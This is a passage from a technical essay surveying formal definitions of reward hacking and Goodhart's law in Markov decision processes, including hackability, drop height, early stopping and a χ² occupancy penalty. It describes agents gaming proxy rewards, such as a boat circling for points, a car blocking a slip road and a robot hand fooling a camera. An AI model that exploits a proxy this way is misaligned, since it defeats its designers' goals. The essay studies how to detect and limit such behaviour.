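*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to the theorem. Skalse and colleagues required only that the set contain two policies with different occupancies. But if there are just two policies, a non-trivial reward must rank one above the other, so two such rewards give either the same ranking or opposite rankings. The same happens whenever all the occupancies lie on one straight line. The occupancies for racing, drifting and circling do, because those for drifting are halfway between the other two, so every non-trivial reward ranks drifting in the middle. The corrected theorem excludes such sets.

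A simplification is harder to find, because it must also keep every tie in the true reward. Theorem 3 gives the exact condition. Let D be the number of independent directions in which the occupancies of the policies in the set differ, and let D′ be the number of independent directions in which policies that tie under the true reward differ. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

D′ ≤ D − 2

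Keeping the ties rules out D′ of the D directions in which the reward could vary. If only one direction is left, the reward can only be scaled up, scaled down or reversed, and none of these merges two policies without merging all of them. (The paper counts independent occupancy vectors instead of independent differences, which makes D one too large. Taken literally, it would promise a non-trivial simplification for a set of two policies, which is impossible.)

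For the robot, D is 3 if rewards must add up room by room. With a true reward of [1, 1, 1], the attic ties with both the bedroom and the kitchen, so D′ is 2 and no non-trivial simplification exists. With [2, 2, 1], only the attic and bedroom tie, so D′ is 1 and [1, 1, 0] is a non-trivial simplification.

Skalse and colleagues also examined an environment with two states and two actions, where the agent has four deterministic policies. There are 24 ways to order four policies without ties, but reward functions can produce only 12 of them. Any reward that ties three of the policies also ties the fourth. So even among deterministic policies, some rewards have no non-trivial simplification.

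On an infinite policy set with no open subset, a proxy may be hackable or unhackable, depending on the set. Suppose the true reward ranks policy A above B and B above C, while the proxy ranks A highest and ties B and C. If the set contains A and every mixture of B and C, the proxy is a simplification. If it instead contains B and every mixture of A and C, the proxy is hackable, because a mixture that is nearly all C scores higher than B under the proxy but lower under the true reward.

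Skalse writes in the post that Theorem 2 is "unlikely to be very helpful in practice". The unhackable proxy it guarantees can be almost the same as the true reward. Under [1, 1, 1.1], for example, the only important change is that the robot chooses the kitchen when it can clean only one room. The theorem also doesn't show that a given proxy is unhackable. Many training methods adjust action probabilities gradually, so the agent passes through randomised policies even if it ends up with a deterministic one.

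### How strict is the definition?

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", mainly because swapping the proxy and the true reward never changes whether the pair counts as hackable, although only the proxy is being optimised. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return is enough to make the pair hackable, even if training would never find it. Their example is an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

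Counting only moves that raise the proxy doesn't remove the symmetry, since every pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders contains such a move. The importance of a conflict depends on whether the agent is likely to visit the truly better policy first. Simple behaviours with a high true return but a low proxy return are a concern because an agent may learn them early. Its designers may then come to trust the proxy, and further optimisation would lower the true return. Skalse and colleagues suggest that later work should weight conflicts by how likely they are to arise in training, or ignore those in which the true returns differ by less than some ε.

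They also stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition requires only that a harmful move exist, however small the harm and however rarely agents make the move. Suppose the robot's learned reward is [1, 1, 1.01]. By Theorem 1 this is hackable with respect to [1, 1, 1], but no move that raises the proxy return can lower the true return by more than 0.01. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is also hackable, but it allows a much larger loss. A robot could go from always cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. Its proxy return would rise from 0 to 0.01, while its true return would fall from 2 to 0.01.

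*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* works out an approximate version, though for errors in a model of the environment. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's transition probabilities are wrong by at most 1 percent in total variation distance, the largest error in the probability of any event. With γ at 0.9, the highest possible return is 10 and the margins can't both exceed about 0.83. With γ at 0.99, the highest possible return is 100 and the limit rises to about 50. A small model error therefore usefully limits exploitation only when the agent doesn't look far ahead.

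Restricting the set of policies can also make a proxy unhackable. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start with a faulty hand-written reward and learn a correction from preferences between runs of the policy that the current reward produces and runs of a reference policy. They prove that once the optimised policy stops changing, the repaired reward is unhackable on the set containing only that policy and the reference policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that the preferences contain no errors and cover every pair of possible runs.

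The optimised policy already scores at least as high as the reference policy under the repaired reward, so unhackability on a set that small requires only that it do no worse under the true reward. The guarantee doesn't cover any third policy that further training might produce. In their simulated glucose-monitoring task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that optimising the repaired reward for longer eventually made performance worse.

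Laidlaw and colleagues instead build a reference policy into the definition itself.

### Is it safe to optimise a learned reward?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned from human judgements are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

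The first half of that claim is well supported. To escape Theorem 1, a learned reward would have to put all policies in exactly the right order, which nobody should expect from a model fitted to a limited number of judgements. The second half doesn't follow because, as Skalse and colleagues themselves point out, the reward [1, 1, 1.01] is hackable but would be perfectly safe to optimise. They also wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, with some care.

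A theorem that accounted for the size of the error would support their claim better. If two rewards never differ by more than d on any step, each policy's two returns differ by at most d/(1 − γ), so changing policy in a way that raises the proxy return can't lower the true return by more than 2d/(1 − γ). With d at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, that is 0.2. But applying this bound requires knowing that the error is small everywhere, including in states that the training data never covered. We can rarely know that about a learned reward, which is a better reason for caution than hackability.

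Validating the policy is good advice even without the theorem, because the advice assumes only that a high proxy return is weak evidence of a high true return. But the validation needs a different source of evidence from the training, since the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera would have passed any test that used the same camera.

Their reservation about symmetry matters most for their argument that a reward for a narrow task is a hackable proxy for broad human values. A reward for washing dishes conflicts with those values partly because some policy washes no dishes and does something far more valuable, which is harmless. The worrying conflicts come from policies that wash slightly more dishes but do great harm to something else. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of conflict.

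### Four stories with the same numbers

The definition uses only returns, so it can't distinguish failures that have different causes but the same returns. Suppose a household robot has a thorough cleaning routine with a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1, and a quick one with a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 2. Any of Garrabrant's four mechanisms could produce these returns.

| Category | Why the quick routine scores higher | What might help |
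|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The designer rated each routine once, with some error, and wrote the ratings into the reward. The quick routine's rating came out too high and the thorough one's too low. | Rate both routines again |
| Extremal | The reward counts floor area covered per hour. At ordinary speeds, faster robots clean more, but the quick routine is so fast that the brushes barely touch the floor. | Limit the speed |
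| Causal | The reward comes from a scent sensor, because clean homes usually smell fresh. The quick routine sprays air freshener. | Measure dirt instead |
| Adversarial | The company that sells the quick routine knows that the reward comes from customer ratings, and has bought good ones. | Use ratings the company can't influence |

In every row, the two rewards rank the two routines in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The same would be true if the agent had tampered with its own reward signal. The returns don't show which row applies, so they don't help in choosing a remedy from the last column.

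The choice of policy set recovers a little of this information. In the extremal story, restricting the set to routines that run at ordinary speeds makes the pair unhackable. But leaving out routines that spray air freshener does the same in the causal story, so a reader who knew only that the pair was unhackable on a smaller set still couldn't tell which mechanism was involved.

A proxy can also count as hackable in cases that hardly anyone would call a failure. In Garrabrant's normal case, with equal variances, the proxy and the goal rank two randomly drawn options in opposite orders a quarter of the time, so any sizeable collection of options almost certainly contains a conflict. But choosing the option with the highest proxy score is still the best thing to do, as Garrabrant advised.

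### Errors that average out and errors that last

The regressional example in the table depends on the designer rating each routine once and keeping that rating. Skalse and colleagues allow random rewards with finite averages, but expected return depends only on those averages, so noise that changes from one reward to the next would matter only if it changed them.

Suppose the kitchen sensor gives a reward of either 0 or 2, with equal probability, each time the robot cleans the room. The average is 1, so the robot's reward function is still [1, 1, 1] and every policy has the same expected return as before. Now suppose instead that a single coin toss decides whether the sensor always gives 0 or always gives 2. Before the toss, the first reward has the same probability distribution in both cases. After the toss, the reward function is either [1, 1, 0] or [1, 1, 2], and both are hackable if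 the robot can randomise.

In general, let e(s, a) be the average error in the reward for taking action a in state s. The proxy return of a policy then differs from its true return by

Σ e(s, a) · η(s, a), over all states s and actions a

If the noise averages to zero, e is 0 everywhere and so is the sum. An error that doesn't average out counts every time the policy takes the affected action, so it favours policies that often take overrated actions. Such an error is harmless if it has the form of potential-based shaping, or if it is the same on every step, since it then adds e/(1 − γ) to every policy's return.

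Garrabrant's error is lasting, since each option keeps the same value of X. Noise that averages out can still mislead an agent that has tried its options only a few times. If the agent tries each option once and settles on the one that gave the highest reward, it is partly selecting for luck, which is regressional Goodhart. The two reward functions are still equivalent in this case, and therefore unhackable.

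## What does Goodhart's law mean in a Markov decision process?

Hackability is a yes-or-no property, and almost every imperfect proxy has it. Karwowski and colleagues instead measure an effect that varies in size. They interpret Goodhart's law as predicting that the true return rises and then falls as an agent optimizes the proxy, and they ask how often this happens in an MDP, how large the fall is and what causes it.

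### Turning the law into a curve

Karwowski and colleagues use the projected angle to measure how far apart two reward functions are. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, so it can be treated as a vector. They project both vectors onto the directions in which occupancies can vary, which removes any difference that amounts to potential-based shaping, and then take the angle between the projections. The angle is 0 exactly when the two rewards put all policies in the same order, and 180 degrees when they put them in opposite orders. In the two-state boat race, the angle between the game's score and the true reward is about 66 degrees.

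Optimisation pressure is a number λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent acts at random, and at 1 it follows the best policy for the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues produce the policies in between in two ways. The first finds the best policy for the proxy reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy), which shrinks as λ rises. The second, Boltzmann rationality, scores each action by how good it would be if the agent acted optimally afterwards, and gives better actions a higher probability. Each value of λ gives a separate finished policy, so a curve plotted across these values doesn't show the history of a single training run.

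The normalised drop height measures the fall. The true return is first rescaled so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. Then

drop height = (highest true return at any pressure) − (true return at full pressure)

(Karwowski and colleagues' 2023 preprint subtracts in the opposite order, which makes the number zero or negative. The conference version corrects the main definition but not the one in the appendix.)

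They write that the drop height is non-zero if and only if the two rewards are correlated at first and anti-correlated later. The boat race is a counterexample when the boat is trained with the Boltzmann method. A boat that tosses a coin at every step has a true return of 2.75 out of a possible 10. With the entropy bonus, the true return rises to about 3.0 as optimization pressure grows and then falls to 0. With the Boltzmann method, it falls from the start, because a boat that will play perfectly afterwards always earns slightly more proxy reward by crossing to the lagoon. The drop height is then 0.275, even though the true return never rose.

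### The experiment

Karwowski and colleagues generated four types of small artificial environments: square grids with up to 14 cells on a side, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip off, random environments with up to 512 states, and trees. They varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 and tested 27 levels of optimization pressure, most of them near the maximum.

For each environment they drew two reward functions at random and set a random share of the values to zero. One served as the true reward. The proxies were ten mixtures of the two:

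proxy = (1 − t) × true reward + t × other reward, with t between 0 and 1

With many states, two random rewards are usually nearly perpendicular, so the mixtures cover a range of angles up to about 90 degrees.

This gave 30,400 data points, and the true return dropped in 19.3 percent of them. Karwowski and colleagues conclude that the effect is "common (albeit not universal)", which is fair. In their introduction, they write that it occurs "with high probability", which is hard to reconcile with a rate below one in five.

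The rate is weak evidence about proxies that people actually design. It depends on how the mixtures are spaced, since a set of proxies closer to the true reward would presumably have shown fewer drops. It also counts any drop, however small. In follow-up tests on random environments, the fitted average drops are only about 1 to 3 percent of the full range of true return. A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' forum post about the paper called it extremely dubious to assume that rewards are drawn uniformly at random.

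The comparisons within the experiment are more useful. Proxies at a larger angle had larger drops in true return, which peaked at a lower pressure. Agents that looked less far ahead had slightly smaller drops. The number of states made no detectable difference, so the experiment gives no reason to think the problem fades in larger environments.

### Why the path turns

To explain the drop, Karwowski and colleagues imagine an agent that follows steepest ascent, changing its occupancies in whichever direction raises the proxy return fastest. In the interior of the polytope of possible occupancies, the agent can move in the direction of the proxy reward, and the true return rises as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the agent reaches a face of the polytope, it can only move along the face in the direction closest to that of the proxy reward, which may lower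 the true return.

An invented example shows the turn. A unit square stands in for the polytope, and each point (x, y) in it represents a policy. The proxy return is x + 2y, which increases fastest in the direction (1, 2). The true return is −0.3x + y, which increases fastest in the direction (−0.3, 1). The angle between these directions is about 43 degrees. The agent starts in the centre of the square.

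| Point on the path | Proxy return | True return | Proxy gain per unit of distance on the way there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.35 | |
| Top edge, (0.75, 1) | 2.75 | 0.775 | 2.24 |
| Corner, (1, 1) | 3 | 0.70 | 1 |

At the top edge, y can't increase any further. The agent can still gain proxy return by increasing x, which the true reward penalises.

True return can fall along a face only if the true reward makes a larger angle with the proxy than the face's perpendicular does. The top edge's perpendicular points straight up, about 27 degrees from the proxy, and the true reward is 43 degrees from the proxy, so true return can fall there. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. The path therefore bends further from the proxy's arrow as optimisation continues, and true return becomes more likely to fall.

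The boat race follows the same pattern. Steepest ascent from the coin-tossing boat first raises the true return from 2.75 to about 4.3. At that point, the boat never leaves the lagoon once it enters. The path then follows the edge between racing and circling, and the true return falls to 0. If the boat starts out racing properly, it is already on that edge, so its true return falls from 10 to 0 without rising first.

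The paper's example has two states, two actions and two proxies, one of which produces a fall. The printed rewards put the other proxy halfway between the true reward and the proxy that produces the fall, but the text gives it the larger angle, so the text seems to have the angles reversed. With that correction, the more distant proxy is the one that fails, as the theory would suggest.

A small angle between the proxy and the true reward makes a fall in true reward less likely, but doesn't limit its size. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an environment with three states, where policies are judged by their average reward per step. An agent waits in a common state, where each attempt to leave has a small chance of success. It then passes through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, reaches a goal, with a reward of 20, and returns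 to the common state. If one attempt in 15 succeeds, the best policy averages about 1.1 per step. If the proxy gives 1.3 for the intermediate state instead of −1, perhaps because people approve of progress towards the goal, the reward turns by less than 6 degrees. The best policy for the proxy is then to stay in the intermediate state forever, which gives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. The polytope is very flat because no policy can visit the goal often, so a slight turn can change which corner is best.

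It is unclear how closely real training follows steepest ascent. Karwowski and colleagues expect most algorithms to follow it roughly, because it resembles gradient-based optimisation. In the boat race, however, their Boltzmann method doesn't follow steepest ascent and misses the initial rise. A commenter on their post warned that reinforcement learning on language models is probably extremely different from moving directly through the space of occupancies.

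### When to stop

If the true return peaks at a turn, an agent that stopped there would avoid the fall. It can't observe the true return, but it may have an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues' Corollary 1 then says to stop before the first step for which

(proxy gain) / (distance moved in occupancies) < sin(θ) × (length of the projected proxy arrow)

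The left side shrinks as the path turns away from the proxy. Once it drops below the right side, taking the step would lower some reward within θ of the proxy, which might be the true reward.

In the square, the threshold is the proxy arrow's length, 2.24, times the sine of 43 degrees, or about 1.53. The first step exceeds it, gaining 2.24 in proxy return per unit of distance. The second would gain only 1, so the agent stops at the top edge, where the true return peaks at 0.775.

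(The pseudocode in both versions of the paper has the inequality reversed, and continues while the gain is at or below the threshold. Taken literally, it would stop the agent in the centre of the square, before its first step.)

The rule can miss an improvement because it guards against every reward within the limit. For example, the arrow (0.98, 0.36) is also 43 degrees from the proxy, but on the other side. If it were the true reward, the second step would be an improvement.

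| Policy | True return if the true reward is (−0.3, 1) | True return if it is (0.98, 0.36) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, (0.75, 1) | 0.775 | 1.095 |
| Full optimisation, (1, 1) | 0.70 | 1.34 |
| Best worst case, (0.5, 1) | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Stopping early gains 0.075 in the first case and loses 0.245 in the second. The last row uses another result from Karwowski and colleagues, who look for the policy with the best worst-case return among all policies, not just those on the path. They subtract from the proxy return a penalty for occupancies that point away from the proxy's arrow. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a similar worst-case approach, training a second network to estimate how the agent's occupancies compare with those of a reference policy. It uses the estimate to construct the worst plausible reward for the agent to train against.

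Karwowski and colleagues tested early stopping on the environments from their first experiment. An environment with 512 states and four actions has about 10³⁰⁸ deterministic policies, so computing the polytope exactly was infeasible. They instead used their two pressure methods to approximate steepest ascent. Early stopping eliminated the drop in every case, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the true reward.

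| Environment | Average loss, Boltzmann | Average loss, entropy bonus | Median loss, Boltzmann | Median loss, entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 43.8% | 44.5% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| Grid, rewards along a path | 40.5% | 41.2% | 37.2% | 36.1% |
| Grid, other rewards | 31.0% | 28.8% | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| Tree | 21.2% | 20.1% | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| Random | 10.1% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Results varied widely around the averages. In random environments, the typical loss of true reward was negligible, but a few runs lost almost all of it. In others the rule gained true reward, as it should when there is a large drop to avoid. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the cases with a drop, and it implies that early stopping gained reward on average only when the drop exceeded about 21 percent of the full range. Most drops were much smaller. They recommend the method when avoiding a fall matters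 more than performing well, and their data support that restriction.

### Where would the limit on the angle come from?

In the simulations, both rewards were available, so the angle was easy to compute. A designer who doesn't have the true reward has to estimate the angle. If the estimate is too high, the guarantee still holds but the agent may stop too soon, and if it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. In the square, a designer who believed the angle was at most 20 degrees would set the threshold at about 0.76, and the agent would go all the way to the corner.

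Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the method and the amount of data used to learn the proxy, or from an expensive but reliable source such as expert judgement. They also outline a training loop that collects better information about the true reward whenever the current limit would stop the agent. They prove that the loop ends at the best policy if the information keeps improving until the angle shrinks to zero, which is a demanding requirement for expert judgement. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for caution, which is that a learned reward can have a low training error and still lead to a policy far worse than the best one. Joar Skalse is an author of both papers.

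The alignment researcher John Wentworth raised a more basic objection under the forum post. He argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation rather than approximation. If a proxy is close to the true goal everywhere, optimising it gives a nearly optimal result. The serious failures come from proxies that are badly wrong outside familiar conditions. For example, Soviet factories rewarded for the number of nails they produced made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. A limit on the angle assumes that the proxy isn't wrong in this way.

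One of the paper's authors largely accepted the point. The angle gives equal weight to every state and action, but people judge a proxy by the situations that ordinary behaviour leads to, so two rewards can look close in those situations and still have a large angle between them. The author concluded that the results would be most useful for training methods that keep re-estimating the distance, and admitted that many of the quantities this requires are hard to approximate.

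Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, limit optimisation without using an angle. They study language models trained on M comparisons between pairs of answers, with a cap K on how far the model's answers may drift from those of the original model. (They measure drift as KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

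σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p is the fraction of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more drift can't raise the ceiling, so they recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). Extra data raises the ceiling slowly. With p at 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 38 percent. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, with R² between 97 and 99 percent, though a 70-billion-parameter model stood in for the human judges. Because the ceiling levels off and never falls, it can show when further optimisation is pointless but doesn't explain why it would do harm.

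### Which of the four mechanisms is this?

Karwowski and colleagues don't relate their geometry to the four categories. The turn at the boundary closely resembles Garrabrant's sampling example of extremal Goodhart, where the edge of a circle eventually determines which point has the highest score. In both, the outcome comes to depend on the limits of what is possible rather than on the relation between proxy and goal.

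But the boundary of the polytope needn't be unfamiliar. A path reaches a face when the policy stops taking some action, which in the boat race is leaving the lagoon. The angle between the two rewards is the same on the boundary as in the interior. The returns are linear and follow the same rule everywhere, so Manheim and Garrabrant's two subtypes of extremal Goodhart don't fit well.

The fixed total of occupancies also acts like the shared budget in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, since more time in the lagoon means less time on the course. The last gains in proxy reward can therefore require less of something that adds to the true reward.

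The experiment is closer to regressional Goodhart. Apart from scale, each mixture is the true reward plus a multiple of an independent random reward, which is Garrabrant's U = V + X with differently shaped noise. The agent does badly because it favours states where the error happens to be high. In about a fifth of cases the true return then falls, which never happens in Garrabrant's normal example. So a rise and fall in true return doesn't establish extremal Goodhart, because independent errors can produce the same curve when the agent reaches a boundary.

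Causal and adversarial Goodhart are not separate cases in the geometry because the angle, like hackability, doesn't depend on why the proxy and the true reward differ.

### What a rise and a fall leave out

Drop height compares the final policy only with others on the same curve, so the same final policy can pass or fail depending on where optimisation began. In the square, an agent that starts at the lower right corner, (1, 0), moves straight up to (1, 1), and its true return rises from −0.3 to 0.70 without falling. The agent that started in the centre also ended at (1, 1), but its true return fell by 0.075 on the way. Both agents finish 0.3 below the best possible true return of 1, which is at (0, 1).

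Purely regressional losses are the clearest omission. Suppose an agent chooses once among 1,000 actions, and both the true value of each action and the error in its proxy score are independent normal variables with variance 1. The action with the highest proxy score has an average true value of about 2.3, while the best action averages about 3.2, so the agent loses more than a quarter of the value it could have had. Yet the true return, averaged over many such sets of actions, rises all the way to full pressure, although a single set may show a small dip near the end by chance.

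A flat curve also passes, as when the boat moves gradually from shuttling to circling and only its proxy return changes. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on language models for legal reasoning, uses a measure that would detect this change. The measure is the gain in proxy reward since the start of training minus a constant times the gain in true reward. The constant is fitted during the first tenth of the run. If the proxy reward rises while the true reward stays the same, the measure rises too.

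The statistical paper *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the flat case weak Goodhart. The correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero among the highest-scoring options, so further optimisation is useless. In strong Goodhart, the correlation becomes negative and further optimisation does harm. The outcome depends on how often very large errors occur compared with very large values of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the usual assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They find that this doesn't change the kind of effect when extreme values of both error and goal are rare, but give an example of over-optimisation when large errors are common. Drop height would detect the strong form but not the weak one.

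## Do definitions built on correlation come closer to the taxonomy?

Laidlaw and colleagues (ICLR 2025) compare the final policy with a fixed reference policy, so their result doesn't depend on where optimisation began, as drop height does. Like Manheim and Garrabrant, they start from a correlation between proxy and goal that holds at first.

### What counts as a proxy, and what counts as hacking

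Laidlaw and colleagues think a definition should leave out reward functions that were never reasonable proxies. If someone optimises the negative of the true reward, the true reward falls, but nobody would call that hacking. They also think the definition should specify how low the true reward has to fall. A language model that ends up giving mediocre answers hasn't obviously hacked anything, while one that produces nonsense has.

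They argue that designers choose a proxy with some ordinary range of behaviour in mind. In their traffic simulation, for example, higher speeds go with shorter journeys when people drive normally. The reference policy represents this ordinary behaviour. Let μ_ref(s, a) be its occupancy measure, scaled to add up to 1, so that returns become average rewards per step. Let R̃ be the proxy reward and R the true reward, with returns J̃ and J and standard deviations σ̃ and σ under the reference policy. The correlation is

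r = Σ μ_ref(s, a) · [(R̃(s, a) − J̃(π_ref)) / σ̃] · [(R(s, a) − J(π_ref)) / σ], over all states s and actions a

R̃ counts as a correlated proxy if r is above 0. It is hackable if, in addition,

J(π) < J(π_ref) for some policy π with the highest possible J̃

So hacking means that optimising a reasonable proxy leaves the designer worse off than the reference policy would have.

Learned rewards fit the definition too. If a learned reward's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then the correlation r is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of 10 percent of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9.

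In the two-state boat race, suppose the reference boat stays on the course nine times in ten and crosses straight back whenever it strays into the lagoon. It never circles, so the score is three times the true reward on every step it takes, and their correlation is 1. Circling still maximises the score, but its true return is 0, compared with about 8.3 for the reference boat. Even a perfect correlation doesn't rule out hacking if the optimised policy can do something the reference policy never does.

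Whether circling counts as hacking also depends on the choice of reference. If the reference is the drifting boat, which spends almost half its time in the lagoon, the correlation is −0.33. The score then doesn't count as a proxy, so circling doesn't count as hacking. If the reference boat never left the course, its rewards wouldn't vary and the correlation would be undefined.

A less obvious weakness is that the correlation compares individual steps, while the definition of hacking compares whole policies. Adding the potential-based shaping from the earlier example cuts the first reference boat's correlation from 1 to 0.28, even though every policy's return stays the same. Karwowski and colleagues remove differences due to shaping before they measure an angle, but Laidlaw and colleagues don't.

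### Hackable in one sense but not the other

The cleaning robot shows how this definition differs from that of Skalse and colleagues. Under their definition, the proxy [1, 1, 0] is hackable with respect to the true reward [1, 1, 1] once the robot can randomise.

A reference robot that cleans each room half the time, independently of the others, has a true return of 1.5 and a proxy return of 1. Over the eight possible sets of rooms, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.82. Every policy with the highest proxy return always cleans the attic and the bedroom, so its true return is at least 2, above the reference robot's 1.5. The proxy is therefore not hackable in the new sense. The conflicts that Skalse and colleagues count still exist, but none makes a robot that is optimal for the proxy worse than the reference robot.

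If the reference robot instead cleans each room nine times in ten, the correlation is still 0.82, but the robot's true return is 2.7. A robot that maximises the proxy and never cleans the kitchen has a true return of only 2, so the proxy is now hackable. This makes sense if the owner would otherwise use the reference policy. But because the result depends on the reference policy, a designer can make almost any proxy count as unhackable by picking a poor enough one.

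### A penalty for unfamiliar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation to bound how much the true return can fall. For any policy π that only does things the reference policy sometimes does,

[J(π) − J(π_ref)] / σ ≥ (1/r) · ( [J̃(π) − J̃(π_ref)] / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the policy's occupancies are from those of the reference policy:

χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1

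The proof splits the proxy reward into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. With both rewards on a common scale, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. A new policy can gain from the remainder only if its occupancies differ from the reference policy's, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that gain to √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any increase in the proxy beyond that must come with an increase in the true reward.

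For the robot whose reference cleans each room half the time, the bound works out as follows.

| Robot's behaviour | Proxy return | True return | χ² | Guaranteed change in true return | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: each room half the time | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom always, kitchen half the time | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | at least +0.44 | +1 |
| Attic and bedroom always, kitchen never | 2 | 2 | 7 | at least −0.12 | +0.5 |

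The last two policies have the same proxy return, but the robot that leaves its kitchen habits alone is closer to the reference and gets the better guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend maximising

J̃(π) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ̃ · √(1 − r²)

In this example, the middle-row policy is best for the penalised objective. The penalty preserves the kitchen cleaning even though the proxy doesn't reward it.

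If the reference boat never circles, r is 1, so λ is 0 and the penalty vanishes. The boat is then kept out of the lagoon only by the condition that the new policy does nothing the reference boat never does. If the reference boat instead stays in the lagoon one time in a hundred when it gets there, r is 0.995 and λ is small, but χ² for the circling boat is about 972. In the units of the earlier table, the penalty reduces circling's score from 36 to about 0.1 and racing's from 30 to 29.5.

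Maximising the right-hand side of the bound protects against hacking but doesn't guarantee an improvement. The right-hand side is zero for the reference policy, so a policy that maximises it can't be worse than the reference. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any correlation below 1, there are cases where a better policy exists and the right-hand side is never positive. They also show that the guaranteed gain, in standard deviations, is at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². At a correlation of 0.2 that factor is about 0.1, so the gain guaranteed by a weak proxy is small for a given χ².

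Laidlaw and colleagues make two changes to the usual KL penalty on a language model's drift, one of which is to replace KL divergence with χ² divergence. If a policy does something 100 times as often as the reference policy, that behaviour adds to the penalty in proportion to log 100 (about 4.6) under KL, but in proportion to 99 under χ². The χ² penalty therefore discourages far more strongly any behaviour that is very unusual for the reference policy.

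The other change is to compare occupancies instead of action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues construct an example in which a policy can slip from a good state into a bad one that it can never leave. If the chance of slipping rises from 1 to 2 percent per step, the action probabilities hardly change, but with γ at 0.99, the bad state's share of the time spent in those two states rises from a half to two thirds. They use this example to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee against a loss of true reward. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, but they expected the comparisons to differ when developers trained language models over longer conversations or with tools.

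### Five experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition and the penalty in five environments. In the traffic simulation, a self-driving car trained to raise average speed stopped on the slip road and blocked the cars behind it, so the motorway traffic never slowed to let them in. The pandemic proxy left out the political consequences of restrictions, and the blood glucose proxy prioritized the cost of insulin. In a small grid world, a robot could stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato looked watered to it. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

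One reference policy imitated a standard model of human driving, another imitated government pandemic strategies, and a third imitated an existing insulin controller. For the language model task, the reference policy was an ordinary fine-tuned model. The tomato robot's reference policy was trained on the true reward and then acted at random a tenth of the time.

The following table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

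| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancies | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not attempted |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

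Both parts of the definition held in all five environments. This only tests whether the definition includes accepted cases of reward hacking, not whether it wrongly includes others. Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned the training so that hacking would occur when no penalty was applied.

The results favour the occupancy penalty most clearly for blood glucose, where the action penalty brought no improvement. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each moment stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose eventually went far outside the healthy range. For the language model, the difference in median reward was small, but the χ² penalty was more consistent. When another model compared the answers with the reference model's, the χ² runs won 52 to 54 percent of comparisons. The KL runs' win rates ranged from 12 to 54 percent because one run hacked the reward.

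For each penalty, the table uses the strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer couldn't observe. Choosing badly can be expensive. In the traffic task, reducing the χ² penalty to a quarter of its best strength brought the median back down to −54.35. (The language model's "true" reward had its own limits. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.)

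### Repairing a reward up to the reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues apply their theorem about repaired rewards to this definition too. The optimised policy does at least as well as the reference policy, so the repaired reward can't be hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, whatever its correlation with the true reward.

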